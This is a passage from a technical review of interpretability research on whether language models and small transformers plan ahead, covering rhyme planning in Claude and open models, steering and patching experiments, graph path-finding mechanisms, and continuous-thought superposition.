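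In the Sokoban network, rival directions suppress each other until one disappears. Haiku shows no sign of this at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal activation, but they should have become more active if "rabbit" had been inhibiting them. However, the editing method blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so it could have hidden competition that passes through other features.

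The rhyme the model favors also varies. Taking the most likely token at each step leads to "rabbit", but sampled lines end in "habit" more often. Once the line reads "like a starving", "rabbit" is four times as likely as "habit". This suggests that the words earlier in the line help determine the rhyme. If sampling produces "like" after "His hunger was", the line leads towards "rabbit", whereas "a" makes "habit" easier to fit in.

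The rhyming sound explains much of how the model finds its candidate words. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound, the activations of both candidates fell below 10% of normal. Many words share the ending, so the carrot in the first line probably also helps the model arrive at "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues say the model uses both rhyme and meaning to find its candidates.

The simplest explanation that fits these results is that the model activates a set of associated words, and each word makes the lines leading to it more likely. To compare the candidates, the model would have to estimate how well a line ending in each word would turn out, and the researchers report no features that do this. They also do not report suppressing "habit" alone, which would show whether the unused candidate influences a line that ends in "rabbit". Another useful test would be to keep the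 rhyme but replace the carrot with something unrelated to rabbits, then trace what makes "habit" more likely.

### Later findings in newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since returned to rhyme with other methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model. They trained one copy of the model, V, to describe an activation in words, and a second, shortened copy, R, to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduces the error

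error = |h − R(V(h))|²

where h is the original list of activations. The description has to preserve much of the information in h for R to succeed.

At the line break, the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit and gives several possible endings. Most end in "rabbit", but one is "That silly habit". This is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 also represents both candidates. Such descriptions often contain false details, and V is itself a language model, so it could have generated the rhyme while writing the description.

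The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations, took the difference Δ and added it at the line break:

h′ = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

When α was 0.5 or more, making the added vector at least half as long as the original, no lines ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", at roughly equal rates. The model may have treated them as two candidates, but they also rhyme with each other, and the researchers did not report changing one without the other. By their count, steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

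Fully replacing the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced the rhyme "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The Haiku result supports their original finding without relying on the transcoder. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

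Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method when they audited Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in five such conversations the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. These cases are less clearly planning, because the descriptions suggest the model had formed a belief about the user's native language.

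Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested a different couplet on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They refined the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues had applied to the chess network. Their version first measures how activations at layer l tend to affect the model's present and later outputs:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t), for t′ at or after t

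The derivative measures how a small change in the activations at layer l and token t changes the final layer's activations at token t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J(l) before applying the output stage shows which words that activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

After the first line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light" in the activations, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. However, they made the swap at every token, including the one just before "morning", so a direct association between "morning" and "light" might partly explain the change from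 "coming" to "morning". The example also gives no sign of a second candidate rhyme.

In another test from the same study, the prompt described past choices between A and B, ending with A, and whether that last choice had made the model happy or sad. It also included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Although the prompt named both strategies, the lens strongly showed only the appropriate one, with words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the model's choice in both cases.

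Unlike "habit" in the couplet, the rejected strategy left little visible trace. A model could produce this pattern with a simple rule to switch when a result is sad, without working out the consequences of each choice. The lens could also have missed the rejected option, because it detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens and describes at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

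## Whether open language models also plan their rhymes

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so several groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They agree that changing a model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line can change how the second line ends, but disagree about whether this shows planning.

When a model plans a rhyme, the coming rhyme influences the words before it. If it improvises instead, it writes most of the second line without regard to its ending, then chooses a rhyme when it reaches the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet, and both need information from the end of the first line.

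### Switching the rhyme

*What’s the plan?*, by Maar, Paperno and colleagues, covers the most models: 23 from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer a model from one sound to another, they averaged its activations over 85 lines of each kind and calculated

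v = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

They added v at the single token and layer where it worked best, then let the model write the second line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The effect was substantially weaker only in the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen steered individual features in Qwen3 models. They generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had the models complete them. The model with 14 billion parameters found an exact rhyme in about 60% of cases, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". They then multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added features from a different couplet at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters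 switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Steering may be able to work more often than this, because the automatic search missed a fair number of rhyme features.

These results show that activations at the end of the first line cause the later rhyme, which is the forward half of planning. But a model that improvised its rhyme at the last word would also depend on those activations. If steering makes "brick" resemble a word that ends in "-ain", it may simply change the sound the model has to match, and the model may not use that information until the last word.

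The models also seem to carry forward a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of either word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B (9B means 9 billion parameters) and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They report this for a single first line, with steering vectors based on a handful of examples. A model that carries forward only a sound doesn't have to represent competing words at the line break, whereas Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" there.

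### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

Backward planning is harder to test, because the words in the middle of the line must make the planned ending more likely. In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued a first line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A reader who had not seen the first line might still guess "light" after "bathed in a golden".

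Maar and colleagues tested for planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model finish the second line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which they estimated from how often the other sounds appeared. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme sound, the models finished it with that sound about as often as they finished normal lines with the original sound. Based on these results, Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal among the models they tested.

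A weakness of the test is that sound and topic are related. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, so the steering vector for "-ight" may encode some of that topic as well as the sound. A second line about darkness would tend to end in "night" or "light" even if the model had not planned the rhyme. For some sounds, the researchers spread their examples evenly over many final words, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

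Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with a different test. They took the second line that a model wrote normally and the one it wrote under steering, and removed the last word from each. The model then finished both lines while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, it should have ended in it more often than the normal line, but the two did so about equally often. In the larger models, steering changed the middle of the line earlier than random sampling would, but these changes did not make the new rhyme noticeably more likely.

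The two tests can give different results for the same model. One removes the first line, so only the words of the second line can indicate a rhyme, and even a small contribution from them is detectable. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and greatly amplified the new rhyme features. The amplified features may have largely determined the ending and hidden a modest contribution from the words in between.

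The researchers also had the models finish the steered lines with steering turned off. They produced the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The difference could mean that the original lines prepared better for the original rhyme, but the figure for those lines is raised by the researchers' decision to keep only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

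The researchers' account suggests that the Qwen3 models mostly improvise their rhymes. A few tokens before the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" become active. These features direct attention heads to the end of the first line, and the heads copy its rhyme features. When the researchers amplified the "near the end" features, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too early. When they suppressed these features, the larger models found a rhyme in fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously completed correctly.

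The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active before the phrase leading up to that word, for example a "night" feature before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued children's stories. With the "night" feature added, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding phrase to fit it.

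### One couplet, two tests

*Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, includes a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A natural second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". When the researchers replaced the model's activations at "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear", the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

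One test asks whether the intervention changed the rhyme. "Appear" rhymes with "fear", so the couplet passes.

Hanna and Ameisen's test asks whether the new words lead towards the new rhyme. Without their last words, the two versions are:

- Original: and hoped that dawn would end the …
- Changed: and hoped that someone would …

The model now finishes each version 100 times, with the activations for "fear" still in place. Ma and Rui did not run this test, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that the model rhymes with "fear" 40 times in each case. The benefit of the changed words is then

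40% − 40% = 0

and the couplet fails. This is a plausible outcome. The original version could easily end in "year", while "someone would" could just as well lead to "help" or "come". If the changed version had produced the rhyme 70 times and the original 40, the 30-point difference would have been evidence of backward planning.

Ma and Rui's prompt also supplied the words "and hoped that", so the intervention could not have changed the opening of the line.

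### The last word and the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions on the planned rhyme worked at the newline token between the two lines. Ma and Rui looked for the same effect in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They compared what a probe could read from the activations at that token with what happened when they changed those activations.

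Researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that a model would write, on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest models, the probes did much better at the newline than at the tokens that followed it. The newline's advantage over the next token generally grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family. In ordinary text, predicting a token eight places ahead worked no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probe results alone might suggest that all three model families plan at the line break.

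The researchers then used activation patching, taking activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often some of the models switched to that rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at one token. Each figure comes from 100 generated second lines, using five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
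| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended much on the newline. In that model, patching the last word in a single layer worked well up to about layer 30. After that, patching the newline worked better, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information from the last word to the newline. Patching only what they carried produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines.

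In the other models, the rhyme information at the newline seems to be a by-product. The newline token attends to the word just before it and picks up that word's sound, which a probe can then find. When the model generates the rhyme, it uses the sound from that word instead of the newline.

Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Maar and colleagues also showed that Gemma 3 27B does not need the newline to find a rhyme, even though steering there can change the rhyme. The model still rhymed well when they prevented later tokens from attending to only the newline or only the last word, but it failed when they blocked both.

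These findings concern where a model stores the rhyme, not whether it plans. A model that always takes the rhyme from the last word of one line could still use it to choose the middle of the next. Ma and Rui did not measure whether the middle words led up to the rhyme, so their negative results for Qwen3 and Llama 3 do not rule out that these models plan in some other way.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced part of how the rhyme influences the middle of the line. Two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end. One couplet began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". Copying the steered activations of just those two heads into an unsteered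 run reproduced most of the effect on the word after "enduring". The coming rhyme thus influenced a word two places before it, and "sun and" leads naturally to "rain". This is good evidence of backward planning, but over a short distance.

### Early commitment in very small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyming word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, intervening at one token at a time. In one poem, this raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%, but only when the intervention was at the last token of the prompt.

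Jacopin called the pattern "prolepsis", a Greek term for anticipation. In this account, a network's early layers determine an answer, attention heads pass it on, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. Llama showed a similar pattern when it recalled facts.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called the token where the intervention works the "planning site". A July revision clarified that this is the token immediately before the rhyme, not the newline, where the same intervention has no effect in these models. This greatly weakens the case for planning, because an injection immediately before the rhyme can push the model to say "around" without any earlier plan. "Early" in prolepsis refers to layers within one forward pass, not to earlier words in the poem. Jacopin also acknowledges that the lack of correction may be a general property of transformers, since each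 layer adds to the output of earlier layers.

In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) had Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B write the whole last line of a poem, and steered them at the newline before it. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The intervention was strong, but its effect did not last to the end of the line. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

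The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme sound rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines only repeated the injected word, "around". Among lines without that word, the number ending in the rhyme sound fell from 17 to 0. Counting every matching ending as a success would have treated this repetition as evidence of planning.

All of these tests depended on the chosen features, so Jacopin also patched the activations at the newline directly in Gemma 2 2B. The replacements came from a poem that was identical except for the last word of its third line, which set a different rhyme. When Jacopin replaced the activations at every layer, the model wrote the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin ran it only on this model, and concludes that the experiments found no plan for the rhyme at the newline,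 without claiming that none exists.

### Planning in code and improvising in verse

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria for telling the two apart one word at a time. They also studied Gemma 2 2B and found its features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that break activations down into recognisable parts. A feature counts as planning a later word if it meets two conditions:

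- It directly promotes that word, which has not yet appeared in the prompt.
- Subtracting it changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

If a feature promotes the word but matters only immediately before the model writes it, the researchers call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the intervention produces nonsense.

Given the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. This contrasts clearly with Haiku, but the result comes from one couplet.

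The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve. They identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. One problem was to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule.

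In one case, the base version of the model, which has had no instruction tuning, represented an alternative that it rejected. When it had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it had features for "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and for a minus sign, which belongs in a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

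The researchers call these competing plans, and the result suggests that the model could have followed either one. But this is a single example, and they do not show that the model evaluated the two formulas. There is also some doubt about what the features represent. In the instruction-tuned version, the earliest feature for "2" acted on the word "find" in the problem description, well before the code began. Removing that feature could have changed how the model understood the problem, not just its plan for the formula.

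The studies also use different criteria for planning. Nainani and colleagues require a representation of a specific later word, whereas Maar and colleagues accept a rhyme sound. A model that carries "-ight" through a line and chooses "light" at the end could therefore count as planning for Maar and colleagues but as improvising for Nainani and colleagues. Nainani and colleagues also require the words in between to change, but those words need not make the later word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen looked for that effect and mostly failed to find it.

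### The strength of steering

Some of the disagreement comes from settings that researchers choose by trial and error. In Jacopin's follow-up study, the best injection strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations of model and transcoder. In one small Qwen3 model, injecting one suitable feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only 0.9%, so the model would hardly ever have written the word.

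Scaling steering vectors by the same multiplier does not make models comparable. Jacopin recalculated the kind of steering vector that Maar and colleagues had used and found that its length ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both by 1.5 therefore changes the two models' activations by very different amounts, which may explain some of the apparent differences between model families.

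Where steering is applied matters as much as how strong it is. In Jacopin's earlier study, steering with average differences never produced the target word in 2,520 attempts on Gemma 2 2B. But Jacopin steered at the end of the prompt and looked for a particular word, while Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound.

### Model size and age

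Larger models generally show more signs of planning. Hanna and Ameisen could switch the rhyme reliably only in their larger models, and those models also adapted short phrases more often. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in models with 1 billion parameters or more, but it was weaker in the small models and stronger after instruction tuning.

Part of this trend may just reflect better rhyming. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the prompts for Jacopin's patching test, too few to reveal whether it planned. In Maar and colleagues' results, the measures of planning also rose and fell with the ability to rhyme.

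Model size does not fully explain which models use the newline, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama made almost no use of it, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B used it. The difference may come from the models' design or training, but no one has identified the cause.

All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and most are very small. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, while some open models now have about a trillion. The strongest commercial models are several generations newer. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about whether current models plan their rhymes, and the trend with size gives some reason to expect that they plan more than the tested models do.

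Researchers also don't yet know how large an open model has to be to reproduce the full Haiku result. In that result, the model has particular candidate words at the newline, and they affect both the ending and the words leading up to it. Gemma 3 27B comes closest, but the evidence is mostly for a rhyme sound rather than specific words. The most detailed studies have been limited to models of up to 14 billion parameters because few transcoders are available for large open models. Patching and simple steering do not need transcoders, so researchers could already repeat these tests on much larger models.

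## Transformers that hold several routes at once

Researchers can list every route through a small graph in advance, including those a network does not take. Chess and verse have too many possible continuations to list, so path-finding is a cleaner test of whether a network represents alternatives it does not choose.

### Working back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in 16-node trees where each node has at most two children. The network reads a list of the tree's edges (connections from parent to child), then the goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

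The first step is the difficult one. The network has to write it immediately, so a single forward pass must establish which child of the root leads to the goal. In this small tree, the root is 1 and the goal is 7:

```
      1
     / \
    2   3
    |  / \
    4 5   6
      |
      7
```

One could start at 1 and explore both branches. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network starts at the goal and climbs, one level per layer:

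- Layer 1 copies the goal, 7, to the last token of the prompt. In the edge list, it also brings the two nodes of each edge together at one token.
- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 7 and adds its parent, 5, to the last token.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 5 and adds 3.
- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in 3 and adds 1, the current position.

The last token now holds the chain 7, 5, 3, 1, so the network writes 3. It does not use nodes 2, 4 or 6. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the path up from the goal never forks. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about graphs with several branches leaving one centre. A network that starts at the goal follows a single path instead of having to follow all the branches in parallel from the centre.

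To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's head with its output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the level the head was thought to supply, so the swap should not affect performance if the head supplies only that node. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence that it solves these problems by considering only the correct route.

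### Partial paths and dead ends

Five of the six layers can each climb one edge, so this method works alone only when the goal is within five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting partial paths at tokens it does not otherwise need, such as commas. The researchers call these register tokens.

Suppose the path is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, with H as the goal. After four layers, the last token might hold H, G, F and E, and a register token that started from E might hold E, D, C and B. The network can join these two segments at E to get B as the step after A.

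A probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing the activations at these tokens with ones from another tree had no effect on performance for paths of up to four edges and very little for paths of five. It considerably reduced performance on longer paths, so the network uses the partial paths.

Some of these partial paths must lie on branches that do not lead to the goal. Register tokens in the edge list compute their partial paths without access to the goal, because the edge list comes before the goal in the prompt and information passes only to later tokens, as in a language model. The partial paths are therefore better described as pieces that may be useful for many possible goals than as rejected options.

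*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a related method in transformers trained on more general graphs. Each node's activations store the set of nodes reachable from it, and the network merges these sets from layer to layer. The network therefore holds information about where every branch leads, including branches it doesn't take.

Brinkmann and colleagues found one mechanism that comes closer to comparing options. In its last two layers, their network identifies the children of the current node and favours those that have children of their own. This helps when the goal is too far away for its other mechanisms, because a child without children is a dead end unless it is the goal itself.

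The heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, and nodes already on the path also lose points. If the network is at node 3 in the small tree and each edge counts for one point, node 5 gains a point from its edge to 7 and loses none, because the heads ignore the edge from 3 to 5. Node 6 stays at zero, node 2 gains one point and loses one, and node 4 loses one. Node 5 therefore scores higher than node 6.

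After the last layer, probes could identify the current node's children with an F1 score of 98.2% and which of them were dead ends with 95.8%. The network thus represents a child it will not choose and whether that child is a dead end, which the scoring rule uses. This look-ahead covers only one step. The researchers worked out the rule from the heads' weights and their contributions in an example, but did not alter the dead-end information to see whether the choice changed. Their analysis covered only prompts that listed the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards.

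A transformer could in principle look further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs one that tests whether the goal lies within a given number of steps of each child of the current node.

### Probability, information and evaluation

Studies of alternatives often measure different things under similar names. If a network at node 3 gives node 5 a probability of 90% and node 6 10%, the 10% does not show that the network has worked out what lies beyond node 6, because even an untrained network spreads probability over its outputs. The same applies to the chess network's move probabilities.

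The activations can contain information about the branch even if the network gives 6 a probability of zero. For example, they may encode that 6 is a child of 3 and has no children. A network that had only copied the whole tree from the prompt would also contain this information.

If the network also evaluates the branch, its choice should depend on where the branch leads. The probability it assigns to 6 should then rise when researchers change the activations so that they represent 6 as leading to the goal.

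### Information about the unchosen branch

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured whether a transformer holds information about a correct path that it does not take. They trained networks of the same size as GPT-3 Small on graphs with two correct paths from node 1 to node 2. The graphs also contained decoys, paths of the same length that leave node 1 but never reach node 2. A short problem might include these paths:

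- Correct: 1, 9, 5, 2
- Correct: 1, 3, 7, 2
- Decoy: 1, 12, 20, 15

Short problems had two decoys, and long problems, which had paths of six nodes, had one. Extra branches made the paths harder to recognise. The network received the edges in random order and could answer with either correct path.

The researchers took the activations from the whole prompt, before the network wrote anything, and used an auxiliary network to compress them into one of 256 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between this code and each path:

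I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here A is the code, B is the path, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The result is zero if the code reveals nothing about the path. If knowing the code halves the number of equally likely paths, the mutual information is one bit. The measure of what they call branch awareness is a ratio:

branch awareness = I(code; unchosen correct path) / I(code; decoy)

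A value above 1 means the activations share more information with the unchosen correct path than with the decoy. The researchers calculated the value only for problems the network solved. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which the network also learned to predict the token after the next one.

| Training | Short: ratio | Short: accuracy | Long: ratio | Long: accuracy |
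|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations contain extra information about the correct path that the network leaves out. The drop between short and long problems is harder to interpret. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed each path into a single code for short problems, but for long ones they measured the information about each node separately and took the average, so some of the drop may come from this change of method. The ratios also don't show how much information there is, since 0.76 bits against 0.1 would give the same ratio as 0.0076 against 0.001.

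The structure of the graphs suggests that the information could come from working back from the goal. The researchers never attached extra branches to the goal, so in a short problem its only neighbours are the last stops on the two correct paths (5 and 7 in the example). A network working backwards would find both immediately. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found some support for this. In short problems, the activations shared more information with the second stop on the path the network went on to write than with the first. In an artificial grammar, by contrast, information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

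The ratio could also exceed 1 if the activations held only the chosen path. For example, a network might always pick the correct path whose first stop has the lower number, and the code might record only that stop. If that stop is number 20, the other correct path must begin with a number from 21 to 28, the highest label in these graphs, while a decoy could begin with any remaining number. The code would therefore share more information with the unchosen path than with the decoy.

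*Before the Choice* (2026) discusses the study and lists three reasons why alternatives might be readable from activations. The network may have stored how its environment is connected, it may have computed the consequences of each option, or the decoding method may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives. More than one can be true.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured statistical dependence but did not change the network's activations, so their study does not show that the unchosen branch affects the choice. One could test this by copying in activations from a graph where the unchosen path no longer reaches the goal and checking whether the chosen path becomes more likely.

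The study also cannot show that the network evaluates the unchosen path and finds it worse, because both correct paths are equally long and count as equally good answers. The decoy is the path the network should reject because of where it leads, and the activations share less information with it.

### Search frontiers in superposition

A language model that reasons in text must choose one token at each step. In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input without turning them into a token. Each of these inputs, called a continuous thought, could in principle combine several options.

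Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph in this way. The network receives a list of one-way edges, a root and two candidate nodes, and has to say which candidate can be reached from the root. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

t(c) = [sum of u(v) over all nodes v within c steps of the root] / √n

where u(v) is the list of numbers that stands for node v, and n is the number of nodes in the sum. In the small tree above, the thoughts would be

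t(0) = u(1)

t(1) = [u(1) + u(2) + u(3)] / √3

t(2) = [u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + u(4) + u(5) + u(6)] / √6

and t(3) would include node 7 as well. To get from one thought to the next, the first layer brings the two ends of each edge together. The second layer attends to every edge that starts at a node already in the sum, and adds the node at its other end. An MLP then removes noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. At the end, the network picks the candidate that has more weight in the sum.

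The number of steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. For a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in text, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of nodes.

In the same study, a two-layer network trained from scratch on problems with three or four steps reached nearly perfect accuracy. Other networks of the same size solved only about 75% of the problems, whether or not they reasoned in text, and a 12-layer network that reasoned in text solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

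To see what the trained network had learned, Zhu and colleagues measured its attention to different edges as it produced each thought. Frontier edges leave the nodes the search has just reached, and optimal edges are the frontier edges on the path to the answer.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From all nodes reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
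| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The training examples showed only the path to the answer, yet the thoughts also gave extra weight to other frontier nodes. Another network, trained to name a random frontier node at each step, did equally well and searched in a similar way. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified version of the network, in which the quantity that controls how strongly the network follows individual edges stays bounded during training. As a result, the network does not put all its weight on one branch.

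A sum of this kind contains nodes but not the routes to them. For example, the thought t(2) includes nodes 4, 5 and 6, but not the fact that the route to 4 goes through 2. The Sokoban network stores more about its competing routes because it marks each square with a direction. The construction also expands all branches equally and checks the candidates only at the end, so it does not evaluate branches along the way. The trained network, however, gives more attention to the optimal edges, which may reflect a learned estimate of which branches are promising.

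### Whether the network needs the frontier

Two later studies tested whether these thoughts contribute to the answer. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) compared networks trained from scratch with language models trained first on ordinary text and then in continuous reasoning. At each step, they measured the weight on the correct next node, on wrong neighbours and on the final answer.

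In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the start, with no sign of a step-by-step search. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in GPT-2 and three other pretrained models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. These models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single forward pass and then carry it through the thoughts.

The networks trained from scratch did hold several options. The correct next node had the most weight, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from a two-layer network, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. This shows that the network depends on its thoughts, but not that it depends on the wrong neighbours in them. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so the removal probably disrupted more than the search. The network had been trained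 to output a particular node on the path after each number of thoughts, and without any thoughts it may have output one of these instead of a candidate.

Accuracy also depended on the network's design. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, a wide one with two layers reached 96.0%, while a narrow one with 12 layers reached 72.4%. The narrow network still reached 70.0% without its thoughts, so it hardly used them.

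Ordinary language models do not seem to preserve several options even when researchers supply them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on inputs that mixed tokens weighted by their probabilities. Replacing a mixed input with its most likely token hardly changed the activations, but this test is rather weak because most mixtures were already close to a single token. They therefore gave a smaller model, Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of random tokens. The model still settled on one token in its last layers, while a randomly initialised copy did not.

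Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the search pattern in networks that should not have it. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages but replaced the continuous thoughts with fixed extra tokens, so nothing fed back from one thought to the next. It showed the same apparent search, with weight gradually concentrating on nodes that lead to the answer. Removing the thoughts changed accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% in the network with feedback, and from 95.4% to 95.6% in the one without. Patching the thoughts also had no effect on the graph problems.

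The thoughts mattered much more in arithmetic, where removing them reduced the first network's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. But Aswal and colleagues found little sign that the arithmetic thoughts held several intermediate results at once. They also point out that superposition requires wrong candidates to be present together with the right one, but in their graph problems most of the weight went to nodes that lead to the answer.

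Both studies are therefore evidence against a working search frontier in pretrained models. The strongest evidence for one still comes from the small networks trained from scratch, but no one has yet tested how removing a single wrong neighbour from these networks' thoughts affects the rest of the search.

### Other continuations of a reasoning text

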